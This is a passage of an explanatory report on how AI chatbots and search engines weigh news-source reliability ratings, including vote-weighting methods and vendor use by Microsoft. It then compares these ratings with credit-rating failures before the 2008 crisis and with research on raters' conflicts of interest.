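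Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reorders pages in this way. Microsoft (2026) says that Bing gives websites a "quality and credibility" score, in its March 2026 report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, which replaced the code of practice. The score depends on how well a site separates fact from opinion, how open it is about its ownership, and which other sites link to it. Outside "trustworthiness indicators" also help determine a site's authority, and the same ranking applies to Bing's AI features. Part of the score resembles NewsGuard's criteria, so a developer that owns a search engine can evidently do much of a vendor's job itself.

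Better sources can improve a model's answers a lot. The most striking result comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already judged. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked information. They were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the claims that belong under each label without assigning the label wrongly. From memory, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers gave them summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90, and scores across models improved by 233% on average. This result is easy to misread, because the summaries came from the same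 site whose labels the models had to match.

But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the top six results 98% of the time. The experiment shows that models can find and use a correct answer in the text they are given, but it doesn't test whether source ratings help them choose between conflicting pages.

The web-search results are closer to that question. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 without a curated database, and 46% of its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article. DeVerna and colleagues used NewsGuard's ratings to score the sites that OpenAI's search models cited, and found that most were highly rated. The sites also leaned left, judging by which Americans shared them on Twitter. Both patterns remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact from the data and when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with the combined scores of Lin and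 colleagues. A filter at 60 points would therefore probably have removed few of these citations. It would have more effect on search systems that choose worse sources, or on topics with little professional reporting. The study used models from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

### Weighing sources that disagree

When retrieved pages contradict one another, the software can treat each source as a vote and give more reliable sources more weight. There is a well-known rule for the simplest case, in which a question has two equally plausible answers and sources make their mistakes independently. If a source is right with probability p, the odds that it is right are p/(1 − p). Odds from independent sources multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. So each vote gets this weight:

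weight = log(p/(1 − p))

A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because its vote is no more informative than a coin toss.

Suppose one source, right 90% of the time, reports that a minister has resigned, while two others, each right 70% of the time, report that she hasn't. The software gives the first source a weight of 2.20 and the other two 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so it puts the chance of a resignation at 62%. Now suppose a vendor has wrongly marked the first source down to 80%. Its weight falls to 1.39, and this ten-point error reverses the software's answer by lowering the estimated chance of a resignation to 42%.

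A developer can't simply divide a 0-to-100 source rating by 100 and use it as p. NewsGuard gives the *New York Times* 100, which would give a probability of 1 and an infinite weight, so no number of other sources could outvote it. *China Daily*'s 44.5 would give a weight of −0.22, and Newsmax's 20 would give −1.39. A negative weight counts as evidence for the opposite answer, so if Newsmax reported that a senator had won her election, the software would treat the report as strong evidence that she had lost.

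The calculation goes wrong because the score doesn't estimate how often an outlet's claims are true. NewsGuard awards a quarter of its points for transparency, and even its criterion on false content is pass-or-fail for the whole site. An outlet with a very low score can still get most names, dates and election results right. Accuracy also varies by topic, and *China Daily* is presumably more reliable on train timetables than on Xinjiang. To estimate p, someone would have to check a random sample of an outlet's claims on each subject. Without those checks, source ratings can be used to rank outlets or set a cut-off, but not for this kind of calculation.

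The sources' independence matters just as much. If the two 70% sources both reprint the same news agency, they should count as one vote with a weight of 0.85, and even the marked-down source would outweigh them.

### Estimating reliability without a vendor

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, tried to calculate reliability automatically. They point out that Perplexity, an AI search company, had reportedly repeated misinformation from AI-generated spam blogs. Their early method, RA-RAG, estimates each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others:

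1. The software turns statements in the documents into test questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?"
2. It searches each source separately, and a model answers from that source alone or says that it doesn't know.
3. The sources vote on each question, all with the same weight at first.
4. The software calculates w, the share of a source's answers that matched the winning answer, and gives the source a new weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.
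5. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

When a user asks a question, the software checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds a set number with relevant answers. It then chooses among those answers by vote.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on three sets of general-knowledge questions, using artificial sources they had filled with true and false documents. In one version, each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. They used 200 questions from each set to estimate the sources' reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. RA-RAG consistently did better than ordinary retrieval and a vote that weighted all sources equally.

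Its weights differ from the logarithmic ones. In the resignation example, the best source would get a weight of 1.7 and the other two would get 1.1 each, so the pair would outweigh the best source even if every reliability were estimated correctly. This makes sense when there are many possible wrong answers, because two independent sources would rarely choose the same one. For a yes-or-no question, the pair gets too much weight.

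The more serious problem is that RA-RAG can count copied stories as independent confirmation. Suppose three of five outlets reprint the same news agency's stories, while the other two do their own reporting and agree with the agency on 40% of questions. The three always form the majority, so each gets a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, while each of the other two gets 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. The copied version then leads by 12 to 2 wherever the two groups disagree, whether or not it is true, and further rounds don't change this. A human analyst who checks who owns the outlets and where they get their stories could prevent this error, which is a good reason to pay a vendor.

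### Blocking listed false claims

Vendors can also supply a list of false claims, which a developer uses to check answers after the model has written them. NewsGuard says its catalogue contains 64,000 instances of false claims that its journalists have debunked, and its own chatbot uses the catalogue as a final check. If a draft answer appears to repeat a listed claim, the software can block the answer, have the model rewrite it or add a correction. Microsoft says that when Bing's systems flag an answer as likely misleading, Bing may withhold it, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

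This is the narrowest use of vendor data and the easiest to check, because each entry is a specific claim. It doesn't penalise an outlet's true stories for its false ones. But it can't catch a falsehood that nobody has listed yet, so it is weakest in the first hours of a news event. The software must also distinguish repeating a claim from rebutting it, although the two can use nearly the same words. A claim can also become true after it is listed. If a minister is falsely rumoured to have resigned on Monday and does resign on Friday, the old entry would block the right answer.

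### Labelling citations

A label beside a citation leaves the answer unchanged and lets readers judge the source for themselves. In 2024, people who had installed NewsGuard's extension in Microsoft's Edge browser could see its ratings next to links from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, according to NewsGuard's *Microsoft’s Copilot* (2024).

Labels have to be visible in the answer itself, because hardly anyone opens the sources. People who saw an AI summary in Google's search results clicked on its sources only 1% of the time, according to Pew Research Center research cited by FDD. Chatbots can also describe a source in the text. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, ChatGPT answered a question about how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president by saying that the figures "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts", according to NPR's *We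 tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Such a description seems more useful than a score out of 100, because it tells the reader what is wrong with the source.

FDD wants AI companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments. This is feasible for retrieved pages, since the software has a record of which pages it gave the model. It is much harder for pretraining, which leaves no record of which sources shaped an answer, so an answer without a label could still reflect state propaganda in the training data.

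Deciding which outlets deserve the label is also hard. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of chatbots' news answers built for the company Forum AI. The researchers sort each cited source into one of six types, such as primary, scholarly or journalistic, and flag outlets whose editorial independence a state has compromised. They flag RT, Xinhua and Al Jazeera, but not the BBC or NPR, which they consider editorially independent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, experts' agreement on state control was 0.93 while the team was still refining its guidelines, but only 0.69 on a fresh set of about 150 citations. An AI judge then matched the final expert labels closely, with an F1 of 0.95, so settling the definition seems harder than applying it.

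NewsBench's current score for sources depends only on a source's type and whether it has the flag. A careless news site and Reuters would therefore get the same score if both count as journalistic and neither has the flag. The test also leaves out answers with no citations, so a model can't lose source-quality points by failing to cite anything.

### Which developers use vendor data

Microsoft is the only large AI developer confirmed to have used NewsGuard's full ratings in a chatbot. It had worked with NewsGuard since 2018, and NewsGuard (2021) announced a new three-year licence in June 2021. In March 2023, a Microsoft spokesman described how the ratings were used in retrieval, but not in training. He told Smith that Bing used them as one "important signal" and that Bing Chat, the chatbot that became Copilot, "inherits the NewsGuard data" through the search results it draws on.

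Bing Chat sometimes included the ratings in its answers. When NewsGuard's co-founder Gordon Crovitz asked it about NATO soldiers fighting in Ukraine, it replied that the BBC said there were none and that a site called Euro News Weekly said there were. It added that NewsGuard rated the BBC as trustworthy and had labelled the sources for the other view unreliable. But NewsGuard's executives told Smith that Microsoft hadn't explained exactly how it used their data. Microsoft's news service, MSN, also used the ratings to screen new publishers, according to *How Microsoft Uses NewsGuard to Support its Trusted, Transparent Technology* (McCoole, 2023).

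The arrangement seems to have ended by late 2025. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* quotes a Microsoft spokesman as saying the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". The Daily Wire is a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, but the quotation is direct and Microsoft had little reason to invent the statement. Bing still uses outside indicators of trustworthiness, but Microsoft's 2026 report describes their sources only as "trusted fact checkers and research organizations".

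In June 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic told the Washington Free Beacon that they do not train their models on NewsGuard's data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. The two denials don't rule out other uses, such as retrieval or testing, and NewsGuard doesn't disclose its clients. Skibinski said that the AI industry had only ever used the company's data through FAILSafe, its product on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. His statement is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own account of Bing Chat, unless he was thinking only of current customers or counted Bing as a search engine.

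FAILSafe is quite different from the 0-to-100 ratings. According to NewsGuard's *FAILSafe*, it contains false claims being spread by the three countries' influence operations, and a database of the websites and social media accounts directly involved in those operations. NewsGuard's analysts will also test a customer's chatbot for those claims. A developer that licenses only FAILSafe gets no score for Newsmax or the *New York Times*. If Skibinski is right about current licences, the scores at the centre of the American political dispute aren't reaching AI models through NewsGuard's contracts.

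AI companies may still be important customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reported that much of NewsGuard's business comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies, but didn't say what the AI companies buy or how much they pay. NewsGuard's own chatbot is still the clearest current example of a product that uses the full ratings to choose its sources.

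Ratings can also reach a chatbot without a licence, because vendors and their critics discuss them on the open web. The Daily Wire found that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, cited NewsGuard when asked whether The Daily Wire could be trusted.

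## How credit ratings failed before the 2008 financial crisis

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its highest grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 securities built from mortgages. In early 2010, only six private-sector companies in the United States had that grade. By April 2010, Moody's had cut 73% of the mortgage-backed securities it rated triple-A in 2006 to "junk", meaning any grade below the BBB range. These figures come from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

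Moody's had nearly a century of experience, but mortgage securities differed from ordinary bonds in ways that made its old methods less reliable and gave its customers more power.

### From company bonds to mortgage pools

By 1975, the large agencies had switched to charging issuers and US regulators had begun to rely on ratings, so issuers were paying for ratings that many of their investors needed to comply with regulations. This caused little visible trouble while most issuers were ordinary companies and governments, because each supplied only a small part of an agency's income and a company couldn't quickly restructure itself to get a better rating.

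A bank can easily redesign a mortgage security to get a better rating. To create a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), an investment bank buys several thousand home loans, pools them, and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies sponsored by the US government, guaranteed many of the older securities. In the 2000s, banks pooled more and more subprime loans, which were made to people with poor credit records. Nobody guaranteed the securities made from these loans, so investors wanted a rating instead. If an agency's first rating was lower than the bank wanted, the bank could swap some loans or change the security's structure and try again.

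Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The three largest rating agencies doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, according to the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) at a hearing on their role in the crisis.

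The agencies could see that many of the loans were risky. Fortune's *Credit crisis 101* (2008) followed one pool of mortgages through Moody's, where an analyst worked from a spreadsheet provided by the bank. Three-quarters of the borrowers had adjustable-rate loans, whose low initial interest could soon rise, and 43% had given no written proof of their income. A pool of weak loans could still produce a triple-A security because the agency graded each security backed by the pool separately.

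### How risky loans produce a triple-A slice

The bank first divided the pool into slices, known as tranches, and ranked them. When borrowers default, the lowest slice absorbs the losses until it is wiped out, then the next lowest does, and so on up to the top. *The Economics of Structured Finance*, by Coval, Jurek and Stafford, explains that many of these slices are far safer than the average loan in the pool. The method is legitimate, but how much safer the slices are depends on how likely the loans are to fail at the same time.

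Take a pool of two loans, each with a 10% probability of default, and a top slice that loses money only when both default. If the loans are independent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always fail together, it is 10%, and the top slice is as risky as a single loan. The general formula is:

P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each loan's probability of default, and ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, from 0 if independent to 1 if they always happen together. A correlation of just 0.1 raises the risk from 1% to 1.9%. So an analyst who estimated each loan's probability of default perfectly could still badly misjudge the slice's risk.

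In a larger pool the error can be far bigger. Imagine 100 equal loans, again with a 10% probability of default each, that repay nothing if they default. The top slice is 80% of the pool, so it starts losing money at the twenty-first default. If the loans are independent, the probability of 21 or more defaults is about 0.08%, so the bank has a good case for selling 80% of a pool of risky loans as triple-A.

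The result changes if the loans all depend on the same housing market. Suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, which would raise each loan's probability of default from 7% to 37%. The average is still 10%, so each loan looks as risky as before on its own. But the top slice now loses money almost every time house prices fall, so its risk of loss is about 10%, more than a hundred times the first estimate.

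Banks had trouble selling the middle slices, so they pooled the middle slices of many RMBS and divided the new pool into slices again, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The agencies typically rated 70% to 80% of a CDO triple-A, although it consisted mostly of slices they had rated much lower. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, the agencies reasoned that if one BBB security went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

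This reasoning missed that slices from separate pools can fail together, as the 100-loan pool shows. If the loans default independently, the slice that absorbs the sixteenth to twentieth defaults has about a 4% chance of losing anything. In a CDO made of a hundred such slices from separate pools, only about four would suffer losses on average, and the CDO's own top slice would look almost riskless. But if house prices fall nationally and about 37 loans default in every pool, all hundred slices lose everything and the whole CDO is worthless, including the part rated triple-A.

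The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how sound loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers in every region where risky loans were concentrated. Software that counts reprinted news stories as separate confirmations fails because of the same mistaken assumption of independence.

Broer notes in *Securitisation Bubbles* that the standard formula depended heavily on a single number for correlation, which was often a subjective judgment because the loans weren't standardised or had only a short history. Broer also shows that disagreement about this number could make the slices sell for more than the whole pool was worth.

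The two-loan pool gives an extreme example. Each loan repays $1 or nothing, and the pair repays $1.80 on average. An investor who believes the loans are independent will value the top slice at $0.99. Another, who believes they always default together, will value the bottom slice, which pays only if neither loan defaults, at $0.90. The bank can collect $1.89 for loans worth $1.80, so it has a reason to keep slicing even if this doesn't reduce the total risk.

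### The mass downgrades

Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. Nicolas Weill, who ran the Moody's team monitoring the residential mortgage-backed securities it had rated, testified that in early 2007 the company still believed these securities had enough protection against losses (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Moody's and S&P kept giving new mortgage securities investment grades (BBB− or higher) for six months after the rise in missed payments (*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 2011).

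The agencies reversed themselves abruptly. In the first two weeks of July 2007, they gave investment grades to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs, the Center for Public Integrity reported. On July 10, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put $7.35 billion on watch for a possible downgrade. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 residential mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

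Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of mortgage securities and similar products in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been rated triple-A, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In November 2007 alone, 500 slices fell by more than ten steps on the rating scale, enough to take a triple-A security to junk status.

Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Senate investigative staff called the sudden downgrades "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". One agency replied that its downgrades reflected the market's deterioration and did not cause it, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. The agency was partly right, because borrowers would have stopped paying whatever the agencies did. But some investors could hold only investment-grade securities, so downgrades forced them to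 sell just as buyers were disappearing, and prices fell further. Earlier, more gradual downgrades would probably have done less damage.

The Commission went further and concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". This is hard to prove because lenders, banks and regulators also failed, and the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) includes 126 pages of dissenting views. It is easier to accept the Commission's narrower claim that banks couldn't have sold the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis without the agencies' approval.

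### Why the ratings were wrong

After the downgrades began, a Moody's manager wrote that the errors made the company look either incompetent or as if it had "sold our soul" for revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. People still disagree about how much of the failure was due to incompetence and how much to the pursuit of revenue.

The case for blaming the way rating agencies were paid is strong. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's employee, called the failures "neither surprising nor unexpected" given the incentives in his evidence to the Senate (*Statement of Richard Michalek*). Griffin and Tang (2012) provide more systematic evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* For 916 CDOs, they compared the size of the triple-A slices that a leading agency approved with the size implied by the agency's own model. The approved slices were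 12.1% larger on average, according to their earlier working paper.

Analysts are entitled to overrule a model when they know something it leaves out, but Griffin and Tang found that the likely reasons for doing so explained little of the adjustments. These were largest where the model supported the smallest triple-A slice, as if analysts were aiming for a size the bank expected. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The findings don't establish motives, and some analysts may have honestly distrusted unusual results, but the adjustments seem to have made the ratings less accurate.

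Rating shopping, in which banks publish only the most favorable rating they can get, was probably a smaller part of the problem than is often assumed. If banks did this, slices with only one rating should have performed worst. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), the full study behind the NBER summary, indeed found that slices rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded. But more than 80% of slices had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for shopping.

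*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found the reverse pattern for CDOs, where triple-A slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The agencies often disagreed considerably about correlations and even asset quality, yet they typically approved triple-A slices of exactly the same size. Each agency also made upward adjustments when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. This looks more like agencies matching each other to keep a bank's business than a bank choosing between independent opinions.

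Many of the people selling these securities also believed in them, so payment can't be the whole explanation. Citigroup, the insurer AIG and Merrill Lynch kept or insured large amounts of the supposedly safest slices. By October 2008, Citigroup had lost $34.1 billion on CDOs of this kind, AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion, according to *Credit Rating Crisis*. A bank that knew the ratings were false would hardly have kept so much of the risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also concluded that these firms had believed their own models.

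Errors in the models also explain the scale of the losses better than the adjustments do. In the CDO example above, making the triple-A slice 12.1% smaller would not have helped, because every asset beneath it became worthless at once. The agencies could have seen the danger only with a better estimate of how likely the loans were to default together.

The way agencies were paid probably helped to keep their models poor. Gary Witt, a former managing director in Moody's CDO group, told investigators that staff had to improve models late at night and on weekends because there were so many deals to rate. He didn't think at the time that the ratings were wrong, but he thought Moody's was devoting far too few resources to getting them right. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists this lack of resources, "despite record profits", among the causes. An agency that spent more on its models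 would have had higher costs and might have had to give stricter grades, which would have sent some banks to a rival.

Lack of competition is a less convincing explanation, at least in its usual form. Three agencies dominated the market, and firms in such a secure position can become careless. However, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations names the drive for market share as a cause, and the agencies routinely matched lenient rivals because they were competing for business. When issuers pay for ratings, adding an agency may only give them another place to take their business. Having few agencies did make it more likely that investors would all rely on the same mistake.

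Others point to the lack of outside discipline. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, put weak SEC oversight first among the causes in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). Agencies also had little reason to fear lawsuits, since they could argue that their ratings were protected opinions. But the same weak oversight and legal protection applied to ratings of ordinary companies, which held up much better, although all three agencies still rated Lehman Brothers investment grade when it went bankrupt in September 2008. It is therefore more plausible that weak oversight and legal protection allowed the errors to continue than that they caused them.

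Regulation helps explain why so many investors bought the securities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that rules restricting some institutions to investment-grade assets encouraged banks to seek top ratings and agencies to provide them. A fund manager who needs a triple-A rating to satisfy a rule has less reason to ask whether the rating is accurate. The manager may even prefer a generous agency, because a riskier security with the required rating pays more interest.

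Many people relied on the ratings even though no rule required them to. James Cayne, who ran the investment bank Bear Stearns, said that "none of us was equipped" to judge whether one bank's AA security was better than another's (quoted in Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*). Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the Commission that the stability of ratings had lulled him and other investors into feeling safe. Repealing the rules would not have given either man the time or the data to check the loans himself.

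The best explanation seems to be that the agencies had too little data to know how closely mortgage defaults were correlated, so analysts had to use judgment, and the need to keep customers pushed them toward higher ratings. Regulation then spread those ratings through the financial system. Companies that rate information sources depend even more on judgment, although few of the outlets they rate pay them.

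### The reform laws

Congress passed its first reform of credit rating agencies before the collapse, but the SEC's rules under it took effect only in June 2007, weeks before the mass downgrades. The European Union had no dedicated law on them until 2009.

| Date | Law |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | United States: Credit Rating Agency Reform Act |
| September 2009 | European Union: Regulation 1060/2009 |
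| July 2010 | United States: Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act |
| May 2011 | European Union: Regulation 513/2011 |
| May 2013 | European Union: Regulation 462/2013 |

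## Who pays the rater, and conflicts of interest

Trust data vendors get their money from advertisers, governments, donors, AI developers and, in a few cases, the outlets they rate. These payers have preferences about what the ratings should be, and economists have worked out when a rater is likely to give in to them.

### When shading a rating pays

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency that privately judges an investment to be good or bad and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the agency to publish the rating. No issuer pays for a bad one, so an honest agency earns nothing from a bad investment. An agency that calls it good collects the fee, but if the investment defaults, investors work out that the agency misled them and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore shades its judgment when:

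fee > chance of being found out × future income lost

Suppose the agency is right 80% of the time when it judges an investment to be bad, and bad investments have a 25% chance of default. If it publishes a "good" rating anyway, it has a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of being found out. If its reputation is worth $10 million in future profit, the expected cost is $2 million, and the false rating is profitable for any fee above that.

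The fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating depends on how many investors take ratings at face value, because sophisticated investors see through the inflation and won't pay extra for the investment. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect the most inflation in booms, when many investors are trusting and defaults are rare. They also expect agencies to be more generous to issuers who bring repeat business.

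Inflated source ratings are probably less likely to be found out, because no event like a default reveals that a vendor gave an outlet 65 when its analysts privately thought it deserved 50. If the chance of being found out in the example were 2% instead of 20%, a favour worth just over $200,000 would be enough to make inflating the rating worthwhile.

Outsiders who scrutinise source ratings mostly look for scores that are too low. An outlet with a low score has a strong incentive to find and publicise the vendor's mistakes, but an outlet whose score is too high keeps quiet, and readers who trusted it may never learn that they were misled. Investors who relied on an inflated credit rating, by contrast, eventually lose money and complain.

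Source raters may have a stronger incentive to protect their reputations than the large credit rating agencies had. Rules that required particular credit ratings kept many investors using those agencies whatever they thought of them, which limited what the agencies could lose. Advertisers and AI developers can generally stop buying source ratings, so a vendor that loses its reputation could lose most of its business.

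### How honest raters can still produce inflated ratings

Ratings can be too high on average even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that this happens when issuers see several ratings and publish only the best. Suppose two agencies each miss the right score by five points, and each is independently equally likely to be too high or too low. The higher of the two ratings is too low only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. So the published rating is 2.5 points too high on average. If the agencies miss by only one point, the bias falls to half a point.

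Skreta and Veldkamp explain why the issuer-pays model caused little visible trouble for thirty years. Agencies mostly agreed about simple bonds, and issuers published every rating because the extra information reassured investors and raised the bonds' price. Agencies disagreed much more about complex mortgage securities, so issuers could profit by hiding the lower ratings.

User-pays removes this bias because investors who buy ratings for their own use have no reason to hide any. But Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market may collapse because investors can rely on ratings someone else has bought. Two small American agencies that charged subscribers, LACE Financial and Realpoint, didn't collapse, but their successors moved towards charging issuers to compete with the large agencies, according to an order by the SEC (2026). *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) notes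 that the issuer-pays model has persisted despite the reforms in the Dodd-Frank Act.

An outlet can't shop for a NewsGuard score, because the company rates outlets whether they like it or not, but a developer could shop for a vendor. Raters disagree widely about partisan sites such as Common Dreams, so a developer that wants to keep or drop certain outlets can compare vendors and license one that agrees. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that buyers of ratings want the truth. A developer that mainly wants a respectable reason for a decision it has already made is more like an issuer looking for a favorable rating.

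### Evidence from changing who pays

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's ratings of the same bonds rules out a general change in the market as the reason S&P's ratings rose.

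The increase averaged about 20% of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P became more generous only towards bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as the basic model would predict.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same period more favorably. It found that once agencies charged issuers, they became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The paper suggests this is because a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired.

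Both accounts could be true, since S&P may have learned more about its best customers and also treated them more leniently. Source raters may also learn more about outlets that pay them, since an outlet that pays for an audit probably opens more of its records than one that a NewsGuard analyst emails for comment.

An experiment with factory audits provides stronger evidence about incentives, because the researchers could change the payments themselves. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants normally choose and pay this auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed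 four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, with a 20% chance of a recheck.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, often just below it. These plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

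The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. This suggests that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour and that the result wasn't just due to more honest auditors getting the work. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most.

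Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. The existing system had formal safeguards, including a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat of losing certification, but these were not enough while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

The rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place. A trust data vendor could ask a second team to rate a random fifth of its outlets without seeing the original verdicts. That would expose carelessness and favouritism, but not mistakes that both teams make because they share a manual or assumptions.

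### Raters that please their users

The user-pays model creates its own conflict of interest. The best evidence comes from Egan-Jones, an American agency funded mainly by investors' subscriptions. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* found that its ratings were more optimistic and less accurate for companies that more of its clients had invested in, and that it was slower to downgrade them. Generous ratings allow institutional clients to invest in riskier bonds, which gives them a reason to keep subscribing.

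Egan-Jones told the SEC that it didn't know whether its subscribers were betting on or against particular securities. The SEC found that staff did know some clients' positions and had told the founder, who was also the main analyst, about at least three of them (*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, 2018). *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* reports an experiment in which raters paid by investors tended to favour their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinise the rating.

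This doesn't make user-pays worse overall. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that charge issuers. They found that neither payment model consistently gave stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several steps at once, which might have been useful in 2007.

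### Reforms that left the payer in place

US Rule 17g-5 forbids an agency from rating a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC reasons that an agency can't easily be impartial towards a client whose departure would hurt it that much. In March 2026, the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones after an insurance company asked for a large number of extra ratings. It was concerned partly because Egan-Jones gives many of its ratings only to the client, so nobody else can spot a bad one. Egan-Jones criticised the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

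The limit helps against a single dominant client but does little about a group of clients who want the same thing. Bolton and colleagues cite SEC figures showing that 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage securities in one sample. That is less than 7% each on average, so most could have stayed under the limit even if all of them pushed for higher ratings.

Another part of Rule 17g-5 is meant to encourage second opinions on structured securities. The agency that a bank hires must list the deals it is working on, and the bank must give other registered agencies the same information it gives the hired one. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) cites an industry group's comment that very few agencies had ever asked for access. In *Comments on the Rule 17g-5 Program (Unsolicited Ratings)*, the economist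 Lawrence White (2013) had called the rule "too timid". He wanted the SEC to make the information public and to drop a requirement that outside agencies rate 10% of the deals they look at, because it discouraged them from looking at any. The lack of interest is also unsurprising because the rule provides no payment for the other agencies' work.

The EU's 2009 regulation bars rating agencies from advising the companies they rate on matters such as their legal structure, assets and liabilities. Without this rule, an agency could help a bank design a security and then rate its own work. But the bank still chooses and pays the agency, and may learn almost as much from published criteria and draft ratings as it would from formal advice.

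In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three largest credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment removes the reason to inflate a rating but doesn't stop issuers from hiding ratings they dislike, so they would also require agencies to publish every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy. That is a reason for rechecks like those in Gujarat.

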